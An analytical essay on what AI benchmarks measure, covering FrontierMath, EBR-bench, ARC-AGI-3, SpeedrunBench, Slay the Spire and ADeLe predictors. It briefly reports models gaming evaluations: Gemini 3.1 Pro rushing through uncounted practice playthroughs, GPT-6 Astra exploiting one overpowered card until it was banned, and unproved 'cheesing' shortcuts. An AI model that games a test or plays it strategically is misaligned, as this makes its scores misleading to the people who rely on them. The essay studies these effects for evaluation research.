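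Models also reach right answers through wrong reasoning on other problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier research that found this happens often, and concludes that it isn't obvious how far such datasets test mathematical reasoning, however hard they are.

Models have since become much better at proofs. Several companies' models scored 83% at the 2025 IMO, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. First Proof (2026), a project that uses problems from research mathematics, probably runs the hardest current test. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions.

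GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that uses Astra, solved nine but cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system in the previous round had solved six or seven. First Proof also had the experts grade exposition and the attribution of earlier work. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's had negative average scores for exposition. A test that checks only correctness would not measure whether a system can also write a good paper about its proof.

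### FrontierMath's three ratings

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced it in *FrontierMath* (2024), no model they had tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. A program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate to early research level, and Tier 4 contains harder research problems.

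The authors of the problems rated them for three demands. systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, a reference page by a third party, describes the scales as follows:

- Background is the knowledge required, from 1 (high-school mathematics) to 5 (active research).
- Creativity is the time a suitable expert would need to find the central idea.
- Execution is the further time the expert would need to complete the proof or calculation.

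Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, describes all three as ratings from 1 to 5 and calls the third "precision". It may have converted the times into levels. The ratings are the authors' estimates, and nobody has checked them against how long experts take.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* presents five problems with solutions. It gives each problem's overall difficulty but not the three ratings, so the ratings below are rough estimates based on the solution to one problem of medium-low difficulty. That problem is to count the essentially different ways to choose four matrices (tables of numbers), each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that satisfy a list of equations.

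| Step | Main demand | Rough rating |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that swaps of neighbours in a row of five objects satisfy the same equations | Creativity | Under an hour for an expert |
| Recall that every such set of matrices is built from seven kinds of block, of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 | Background | 3 or 4 |
| Count the ways to make 1,000 from blocks of those sizes | Execution | Minutes with a computer |

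The last step is like counting the ways to pay 1,000 with coins worth 1, 4, 5 and 6, where the coins worth 1, 4 and 5 each come in two designs. The answer is 625,243,878,951. A tester could remove most of the need for creativity by mentioning the five objects in the question. FrontierMath already reduces the demand for execution by letting models run Python programs, so a model mainly has to recognize a disguised piece of standard theory.

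The solver also has to guess what the author meant. One condition requires the matrices Aᵢ and Aⱼ to commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ) unless 3j − i is a positive multiple of 5, in which case a different equation applies. For i = 1 and j = 2 the expression equals 5, so the pair is an exception, but for i = 2 and j = 1 it equals 1, so the same two matrices must also commute. Together with the other conditions, this forces them to be equal. The same happens with the other exceptional pairs, so all four matrices are equal and the answer is only 1,001. The published solution doesn't apply the commuting requirement to the exceptional pairs, so a model that answered 1,001, which is correct for the problem as written, would get no credit.

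Errors were common in FrontierMath. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, a second version addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Wrong reference answers in the first version could cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so older scores partly reflect those errors.

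### How o3-mini got its answers

FrontierMath is designed to have answers that are impossible to guess. Many are huge numbers, and a solver who hasn't done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. This rules out blind guessing, but a solver who works out a few small cases, spots a formula and applies it without proving it will still get the exact number if the formula is right.

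Epoch AI looked for this in the reasoning of o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025 running at high effort. OpenAI supplied 29 complete records of the model's reasoning on FrontierMath problems, and fourteen mathematicians read them. Thirteen of the records ended in a correct answer.

The mathematicians agreed that the model could draw on a lot of mathematics. They rated its ability to bring in relevant results at least 3 out of 5 in about two thirds of the records, and it often found the right theorem even when the problem's author had hidden which one was needed. In one case it got the right answer by making a correct conjecture and using it without trying to prove it. Such shortcuts, which Epoch AI calls "cheesing", occurred in a substantial minority of the correct solutions.

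The model mostly lacked precision and creativity. About three quarters of the records contained invented or misremembered details, such as garbled formulas. One mathematician said that the model tried a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once they ran out. Only about 18% of the wrong answers came from nearly correct reasoning.

The study is small, and OpenAI ran the model on only a subset of the problems, so 13 out of 29 is not a reliable success rate. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what produced the answer. But a comparison with proof contests supports the same conclusion. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by a former competitor, notes that o3-mini-high scored 32% on FrontierMath with a Python tool, yet its writer knew of no recent IMO problem that the model could solve. IMO problems require much less background, so the model should have solved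 some of them if difficulty were all that mattered.

Deep Think, released later in 2025, scored 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4. Epoch AI compared its results with the authors' ratings.

| Rating | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Background | −0.22 |
| Precision | −0.24 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

Deep Think did worse on problems that required more background or precision. The correlation with creativity was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). This doesn't show that Deep Think was creative, because a solver who already knows a trick doesn't have to invent it. One author thought a formula in their problem appeared nowhere in the literature, until a model found it in slides the author had made and forgotten. The creativity ratings may therefore describe what people need to solve a problem better than what a model needs, since the model has read far more.

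Deep Think still made informed guesses. On a variant of one public problem, it sometimes recalled the required formula from a research paper. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extending the pattern.

By July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 83% on Tier 4, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 87.8%. The problems had changed in the meantime, but corrections can't explain most of an increase from 10% to over 80%. The newer models must be far better at finding correct answers to such problems. These scores don't show how often the models still skip a proof. The October results from First Proof are better evidence that the best systems can now supply one, at least when a short proof exists. OpenAI reported Sol's scores and Epoch AI reported Fable's. If both used the 41 private problems in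 Tier 4, the models differ by only two problems there, which is weak evidence of which one is better.

### Thirty-five skills in 2,599 questions

FrontierMath uses three ratings. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides mathematics into 35 skills, of which 22 are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials and probability, and 13 are cognitive skills, such as diagnosing errors.

They then made a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill, and put a 1 wherever the question required the skill. A question about the longest side of a right triangle might get a 1 for Euclidean geometry and for operations on numbers, and a 0 for graph theory. A language model proposed the skills and filled in the table. Experts reviewed all the skills but only a tenth of the table's entries. The questions came from the mathematics parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice,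 and from MATH500, which asks for free-form answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran 41 models on the questions and used a form of item response theory to estimate each model's level on each skill. A small neural network predicts a model's chance of answering a question correctly, using only its levels on the skills marked in that question's row. The network's design guarantees that a higher level on a skill never lowers the predicted chance.

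The main findings were these:

- For 18 of the 35 skills, the estimated level correlated strongly (above 0.7) with accuracy on the questions that require the skill, in at least two of the three benchmarks.
- Nineteen skills had more than ten questions in every benchmark. For 14 of them, estimates from any two benchmarks correlated above 0.5.
- The estimates predicted which unseen questions a model would solve, with a score between 0.77 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

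The first finding is partly a result of the method, as in Ai2's audit, because both numbers come from the same answers. The second would also occur if some models were better at everything. The 41 models range from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, so a strong model would probably get high estimates for algebra from every benchmark. To pass Campbell and Fiske's checks, the algebra estimates from two benchmarks would have to match each other more closely than they match the geometry estimates.

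The predictions also look more impressive than they are because Zhang and colleagues compare them with a weak baseline. The baseline uses a single overall ability and assumes that every unseen question is equally difficult. It therefore gives a model the same chance on every question, so it can only score exactly 0.5. The skills do help predict which questions a model will fail, but if all models find probability harder than arithmetic, the table could do this even if every model had the same profile. A fairer baseline would use the average success rate of all models on questions with the same skills.

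The table also shows how differently the three benchmarks are composed. These are the shares of questions that require some of the skills.

| Skill | MMLU mathematics | MMLU-Pro mathematics | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations on numbers | 45% | 22% | 25% |
| Expressions and equations | 24% | 14% | 33% |
| Probability | 5% | 14% | 3% |
| Integral calculus | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Combining ideas and judging solutions | 59% | 62% | 66% |
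| Recalling definitions, formulas or procedures | 3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Designing a procedure | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying out a procedure | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that is weak at probability would lose more points on MMLU-Pro than on MATH500, though both scores are labelled "mathematics". The last two rows of the table can't be right, because solving an equation means carrying out a procedure, and a third of MATH500 involves expressions and equations. The language model that filled in the table presumably counted this work under other skills. As a result, the framework can't separate planning from execution on these benchmarks, although its list of skills includes both.

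### New ideas and open problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a separate collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI expanded it to 50 problems in July 2026. Each one comes with a program that checks a proposed answer, even though nobody knows a correct one. For example, one problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Checking one table is easy, but there are far too many possible tables to check them all. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

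A model can't have copied such a solution from a textbook, and the result is useful in itself. It is harder to tell whether the solution contains a new idea, because the program checks only the answer. In *About FrontierMath*, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on the project's editorial board, distinguishes between filling gaps in what mathematicians know and extending the boundary of that knowledge. By then, AI had filled gaps very well, often by linking distant fields. For instance, the solution to the unit distance problem applied deep results from number theory to combinatorics. Mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether this new use of old theory counts as a new idea.

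In July, before OpenAI's October release, Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. That statement doesn't establish a limit on what AI can do now. Making that judgement also required experts to read the solutions. Daniel Litt, another board member, points out that when the goal of a problem is to set a new record, only examining the method afterwards can show whether the model did something new or just used more computing power.

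It can also be unclear whether a human or an AI had the idea. When a team used AI to solve a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, one member said the boundary between the human and AI contributions was unclear. Epoch AI first recorded the problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced a third category, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was essential but didn't work alone.

Hindsight also affects which problems stay in the collection. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs, which generalize networks. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the mathematician who proposed the problem had expected a solution to be publishable and planned to write it up. Months later, Epoch AI removed the problem because it no longer seemed notable enough. That may have been right, but a problem can look less important once someone has solved it.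 If solved problems were often removed for this reason, the collection would understate what AI had achieved.

Failures are even harder to interpret, because some problems may have no solution that the programs could accept. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%. The benchmark also has no percentage scores, because Epoch AI retires each problem once AI has solved it. Checking answers by program also favours problems that ask for a particular object or algorithm. For example, a problem could ask for a counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, but not for a proof of the conjecture.

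Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark without that restriction. It contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and AI systems must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. This allows proofs that no object of a certain kind exists, but a system with the right idea could still fail because it must write the argument in a form that a computer can check. Bloom, who selected the problems, says that in many areas writing such a proof is much harder than finding an informal argument that seems to work.

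## What do long-horizon game benchmarks measure?

A long-horizon task takes many steps, and early choices limit what is possible later. Games are convenient for this because the rules determine who has won and a tester can restart them as often as necessary. Game benchmarks tend to be labelled as tests of something broad, such as planning, strategy or learning from experience. But a game that lasts for hours also requires memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so its harness (the software that connects it to the game) has to drop or summarize what happened earlier. How the harness does this can change the score a great deal.

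### A test of learning

Epoch AI released EBR-bench in July 2026. A model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers several times in a row and takes notes as it goes. In the game, it explores a wilderness and completes objectives. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark tests learning capabilities and serves as a proxy for learning on the job.

Epoch AI chose the game mostly because it makes little use of abilities other than planning and execution. Few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorized good strategies. Nearly everything happens on cards, so a model needs little spatial reasoning, and one that struggles with images gets a text tool for finding routes on the map. The player has to build a deck before setting out and then play it well, turn by turn, through a segment that takes an experienced person two to four hours.

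Learning is a change in performance, but the leaderboard ranks models by their final scores. A model that completed 15 of the 21 objectives on every playthrough would rank above one that climbed from 2 to 12, even though only the second had learned anything. Epoch AI later began to measure improvement separately, but has not changed how the leaderboard ranks models.

### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

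Ou and Burnham (2026) reported the first results in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. They gave each model the rulebook, a card database and a map, and told it that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives one experienced player completed. The newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

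Most of the tactical mistakes involved fatigue, the game's version of damage. When a player takes fatigue, cards move from the top of the deck to a separate stack, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The number of cards left is therefore the player's health, time and resources at once.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
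| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula. If the 24-card deck loses one card a round in normal play and f more to fatigue, it lasts 24 / (1 + f) rounds. A model that cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.1 would get 11.4 rounds a day instead of 7.7, even if it pursued the same objectives.

An expert deals with threats using few resources before pursuing objectives, but the models often went straight for the objectives. Ou and Burnham call this poor tactical execution. It could equally count as poor short-range planning, since the player has to decide which threats are worth a card.

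The models also explored very little. Ou and Burnham estimate that the strongest deck might be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Players choose one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 broad types of deck. In the practice playthroughs, every model used its most common type at least half the time, and at least one used nothing else. Newer models did not explore more than older ones, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

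A model that never tries a second deck can't learn from experience which deck is better, however good its memory is. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted. The flat scores may reflect how the models chose to practise as well as how much they could learn from practice.

### Having a strategy and following it

Ou and Burnham then gave the models a guide with all the strategic and tactical advice that one experienced player could think of, so that the models wouldn't have to learn it themselves. Scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, but remained well below 20. Ou and Burnham considered this a modest gain, given that the guide was essentially the answer key.

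The guide probably wasn't a complete plan, so we can't conclude that most of the remaining gap comes from execution, as we could if a tester supplied a perfect plan for the dinner. Epoch AI soon replaced it with a guide that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to take in the game. According to a note added to the original report, the new guide raised scores by more.

A player who has read that fatigue matters still has to work out, in every round, which threat to remove and with which card. Some of the models' trouble in following the first guide probably came from having to turn general advice into particular moves, and the second guide did part of that for them. So when a model is given a sound strategy and still plays badly, the strategy may be too general to settle the decisions the model gets wrong, and the failure isn't necessarily one of execution.

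### Two verdicts on one benchmark

At the end of July, Epoch AI changed the scoring from the average of the last fifth of the playthroughs to the better of the last two. This change alone raises scores. If a model's results vary with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, the better of two playthroughs will on average be about 1.1 objectives above its mean.

The same update introduced a learning score. Epoch AI runs a model for ten playthroughs and takes the better result of the last two. It then subtracts the result of a separate run with only two playthroughs, in which the model has to do its best immediately. This score fits the label much better than the leaderboard score does, because a model that plays well from the start but doesn't improve gets zero.

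Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, an auditing organization, to review the first version of the benchmark. The auditors found no particular flaws in it as a game and called it "extremely well constructed", though they did find a software bug, which Epoch AI fixed in August. As a test of learning, they concluded only that it "may measure continual learning", and that its set-up kept models from showing what they could do. A benchmark's label can therefore be doubtful even if its tasks and marking are sound.

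The auditors' doubts were about memory. A model can carry a lesson from one playthrough to the next only through its notes or through compaction, in which the harness or the model's provider replaces a long history with a shorter version. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction.

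Epoch AI declined both suggestions because it considers note-keeping and coping with compaction important abilities in their own right. This is reasonable, since agents at work will have to keep their own notes in order, but it means the benchmark tests more than its label covers. A model that doesn't improve may have failed to notice a lesson, or may have noticed it and never written it down. An outsider can't tell from the learning score which happened.

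### The effect of memory settings

In August, Epoch AI compared how models scored when the harness compacted the history at 250,000 tokens and when it waited until the history filled about 90% of what the model could read, usually 880,000 tokens for OpenAI's models and around 950,000 for the others. The table shows how much each model's score rose or fell with the earlier compaction.

| Model | Change in percentage points | Change in objectives (of 21) |
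|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Keeping more of the history hurt GPT-5.5 about as much as the first strategy guide had helped models at launch, but it helped Claude Fable 5. Moving both models from the late setting to the early one would change the gap between them by 25 percentage points, or more than five objectives. The choice of setting could therefore decide which of two models looked better at "learning".

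For a while, Epoch AI ran each model with both history lengths and reported the better result. Since September it has used a 250,000-token history for every model except the Claude Fable series, which gets the longer one. This brings each model closer to its best performance, but it also means the test differs slightly between models.

### People, Astra and one card

The expert's 20 objectives came from one player, so Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under conditions close to the models'. They used a text interface and had ten playthroughs. The last two counted unless the player chose to stop early. Two people dropped out. The benchmark's creators recruited all of them through their own networks, and some already knew the game, so their average is probably higher than the general public's would be.

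GPT-6 Astra appeared in September and, according to Epoch AI's page of Benjamin Ou's reports, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it skip much of the game, including the need to travel efficiently and manage fatigue. Earlier models had used the card, but none had exploited it fully.

Epoch AI banned the card. It argued that the benchmark should measure learning across the whole game instead of whether a model can find "one weird trick". It also checked that several other leading models scored about the same without the card, so older results should remain comparable.

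The ban is defensible because it kept the benchmark useful. One discovery had come to decide most of the score, and a test on which a model keeps getting full marks can't show further improvement. There is also a good case against the ban. The card was legal, the best human player in Epoch AI's study had used it too, and finding out that one card beats careful play is arguably just what someone should learn from practising a game. The ban also changed the benchmark's demand profile without changing its label. A model now has to manage fatigue and travel well to get a high score, so the score depends more on accurate play and less on spotting an exceptional strategy.

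Astra also might not have needed experience to find the trick, since it could have spotted the card's potential in the card database before playing. Epoch AI could check this by comparing runs of two playthroughs with runs of ten. If Astra exploits the card equally often in both, its perfect scores show skill in reading rules and would have been weak evidence of learning even without the ban.

The ban also complicates comparisons with people. The human players took part before the ban, and the best of them used a card that models can no longer use. Some of the effects extend beyond the benchmark, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists EBR-bench among those used to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index.

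### Signs of learning

At the time of the audit, models' learning scores on the benchmark were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, in one of Epoch AI's settings, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. Epoch AI observed that more capable models also took better notes.

Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes three more recent models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain of 5 objectives, unless that gain was specific to one setting.

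Comparisons with human learning need care. The same person can't start afresh, so Epoch AI subtracts people's results on their first two playthroughs from their results on the last two. People knew the first two wouldn't count and might have held back, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch AI read the game records and saw no one doing this.

Ou and Burnham took the flat July scores as evidence that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on, but warned that there might be an easy way to get better results. New models released over the next few months changed the result, though it is hard to know how much of the change came from learning better and how much from writing better notes.

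### One model at 62.7% and 98.6%

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning together with execution. Memory isn't one of the four, but it can greatly affect the score.

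ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, which also keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compact the conversation when it gets long. Neither harness includes instructions on how to play. The table gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

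| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra scores 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, its score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%. The games are the same, so Astra can evidently work out their rules and reach their goals, and most of the drop in its score with the Standard harness must come from losing track of its earlier work. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter also cost less ($17,332, compared with $26,098), presumably because Astra didn't have to redo its reasoning.

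Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in visible text, which it can keep as notes, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from one turn to the next, although they had no scratch pad. With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person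 on 96% of the levels.

The 99.9% score OpenAI announced came from the Provider Adapter at high effort. Fortune (2026) noted a disclaimer that OpenAI's scores are the highest achieved at any effort level, and quoted Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy on companies re-running tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Choosing the best effort level gained Astra only 1.3 points over maximum effort in the same harness, while the choice of harness made a difference of 36 points.

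A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Programs like these do much of the execution and some of the planning, so ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

### Pokémon and the design of SpeedrunBench

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a Pokémon game in 2025 after more than 400 hours of play. Once several models can finish a game, completion no longer separates them, so *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, measures how fast they finish. It covers ten games, each run in three settings that make different demands.

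| Setting | What the agent receives | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Online | The current screen | Chooses the next action or a few actions while the game runs |
| Offline-Scratch | No example of a successful run | Writes the whole list of button presses, sees when or whether it reached the goal, and revises it |
| Offline-Seed | A list of button presses that reaches the goal | Edits the list to make it faster |

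In the online setting, an agent has to interpret images. The offline settings need no images, so a model that interprets them poorly can still do well. The agent has to find a route in Offline-Scratch but is given one in Offline-Seed.

In the online setting of Pokémon Blue, three models reached the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames (about 44 minutes of game time), GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while the human record is 40,435. A test that measured only whether a model got the badge would have given all three the same score. Kimi K3 got stuck much earlier, at the point where the player receives the Pokédex.

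Kimi K3 failed at Pokémon when playing online, but it could reason about the game well enough to improve on a stronger player's route. Fujinuma and colleagues also gave it the list of actions from Opus 5's run, in which Opus 5 had twice lost all its Pokémon in battle and blacked out. Kimi K3 found a way to avoid the second blackout and shortened the run considerably. Its online failure is therefore weak evidence about its ability to plan. Other benchmarks add software that changes what the model has to do. LMGame-Bench, for example, gives models help with perception and memory, so its scores can't be directly compared with those of a model that has only the screen.

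In Offline-Seed, all eleven agents playing SuperTux, a free platform game, started from the same supplied route, a slow run of 9,498 frames. Eight of them could also reach the goal from scratch, and surprisingly, all eight were much faster without the supplied route.

| Agent | From scratch | Starting from the slow run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,844 frames | 9,428 frames |
| GLM 5.3 | 1,845 frames | 8,412 frames |
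| GLM 5.2 | 2,405 frames | 8,887 frames |

The other three agents never reached the goal without the example. For them, the supplied route made up for an ability they lacked, as a supplied plan should. The stronger agents could find a route several times faster, but they only made small edits to the slow one they were given. The dinner calculation assumed that a plan from the tester can only help, but here a working but slow plan hid the route-finding ability of most of the agents. A tester who supplies a plan therefore has to supply a good one or tell the model that it may discard the plan.

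Fujinuma and colleagues found that the amount of testing an agent could do within each turn mattered more than which model it used. Even a benchmark that separates demands this carefully can therefore measure the amount of testing allowed as much as the model. They also label the settings a little inconsistently, saying in one place that Offline-Seed is the setting that demands exploration and in another that exploration matters especially in Offline-Scratch, so the descriptions of what each agent receives are more useful than the names of the abilities.

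The choice of games helps separate a model's prior knowledge of a game from its other abilities. Fujinuma and colleagues pair famous games with free games of the same type that people have written much less about: Super Mario with SuperTux, Pokémon with Tuxemon, and Mario Kart with TuxCart. If a model does well on the famous game but badly on its counterpart, memorized routes are a likely reason, provided the two games are otherwise about equally hard.

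### Two ways to win at Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a video game in which the player climbs a tower and fights its inhabitants with a deck of cards. Between fights, the player picks new cards and chooses a route. Losing one fight ends the run. To play well, the player must plan the deck far ahead and calculate accurately in each fight.

SpireClimb, another benchmark from Epoch AI, has language models play a Slay the Spire game by clicking on the screen. Ou and Chen (2026) report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that leading models could barely beat the game months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, present the benchmark as a test of long, complex tasks and suggest that a model that does well may be better prepared for work on a computer. The same score could reasonably be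 labelled as a measure of planning or of computer use.

Amber Eye plays the same game differently. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes how the developer trained the program on a desktop computer for about a month. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games against the tower, learning from which ones it won. The method follows AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Amber Eye searches 262,000 possible positions before each move. It controls the game through a software add-on, so it doesn't need to find buttons on a screen.

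AlphaDefect is a research system that specialises in the sequel, Slay the Spire 2. It wins about 80% of its runs at Ascension 10, the top difficulty, according to *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル* (Kaneko, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers.

| Player | Game and difficulty | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Original, base | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original, hardest | 17% |
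| GPT-6.1 Sol | Original, hardest | 20% |
| Amber Eye | Original, hardest | 90% |
| Top human players | Original, hardest | about 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sequel, hardest | 35% |
| AlphaDefect | Sequel, hardest | about 80% |
| Top human players | Sequel, hardest | about 95% |

Amber Eye's 90% comes from 100 runs and has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so it may be no better than the best human players. It also plays only one of the game's characters, the Ironclad, so these comparisons are approximate. Even so, the gap between Amber Eye and the language models is very wide.

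Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about the original game, which is nearly a decade old. Epoch AI used the sequel, released in 2026, to check how much this training helps. Astra won more often on the sequel, partly because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. It also did better relative to the top human players, winning 37% as often as they did, compared with 20% on the original. This is evidence that Astra's results don't come mainly from memorized facts about the original. Those facts could still have a smaller effect, because knowing the original probably helps a player with the sequel.

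### Does a win show strategic planning?

Amber Eye plans in the sense that it compares possible sequences of moves and picks one that is likely to win. But it can't plan a dinner, or even play Earthborne Rangers. If a leaderboard listed its 90% under "strategic planning", the score would justify expecting good strategy only in Slay the Spire. We tend to infer more from a language model's score on the same game because a language model can attempt other tasks, but we still need separate evidence of whether its skill carries over to them.

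A low score is just as hard to interpret. Astra's 17% at the top difficulty could come from poor choices of cards and routes, miscalculated fights, or clicking the wrong thing. Wrong clicks are the least likely cause, because Astra wins 98% of its runs at base difficulty using the same screen, although a mistake is less likely to lose an easier game.

Poor calculation is harder to rule out. Suppose a run contains 20 dangerous fights with independent outcomes. Raising a player's chance of surviving each fight from 91.5% to 99.5% would raise the share of runs they win from 17% to 90%. A model with excellent long-range strategy could therefore win far less often than Amber Eye because of occasional mistakes in combat. A badly built deck could produce the same win rate by making every fight more dangerous.

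Combining the two players could show whether Astra's weakness is strategy or tactics. Astra would choose the cards and the route while Amber Eye fights, and then they would swap roles. If Amber Eye wins most of its runs with Astra's decks, Astra's strategy is good and the benchmark has mostly been measuring its tactics. If those runs still fail, Astra's strategic choices are probably the weak point. This test could mislead if the two play so differently that a deck suits one but not the other, so a tester would also want to try Astra's decks with a strong human player.

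In a simpler experiment, which needs only Amber Eye, its developer could cut the search from 262,000 positions per move to a few hundred, first in the fights and then in the choices between them. If the win rate fell sharply only when search was cut in the fights, "tactical calculation" would be a better label than "strategic planning" for what separates strong from weak players at this difficulty, at least among players like Amber Eye.

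## What can a demand profile do that one score cannot?

Predicting which new items a model will solve is a harder test of a demand profile's usefulness than explaining a score after seeing it. A single score helps little with such predictions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this average doesn't distinguish the contest's easiest problem from its hardest.

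### Predicting one answer at a time

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor takes an item's 18 ADeLe ratings and the chance that a guess would be wrong, and estimates how likely the model is to solve the item. Each is a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. One tree might check whether the item's formal-science rating is above 3, then whether its logic rating is above 2, and so on. The researchers trained each predictor on nine tenths of the items, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every item.

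They compared it with two predictors that used the wording of the question instead of the ratings. One was a random forest given numerical codes for the words, and the other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained further for this job. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the last two columns, the training data included no items from the task or benchmark being tested. The bottom row, from the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, uses only GPT-4o's rating of each item's overall difficulty.

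| What the predictor uses | Unseen items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Wording (Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Wording (word codes) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

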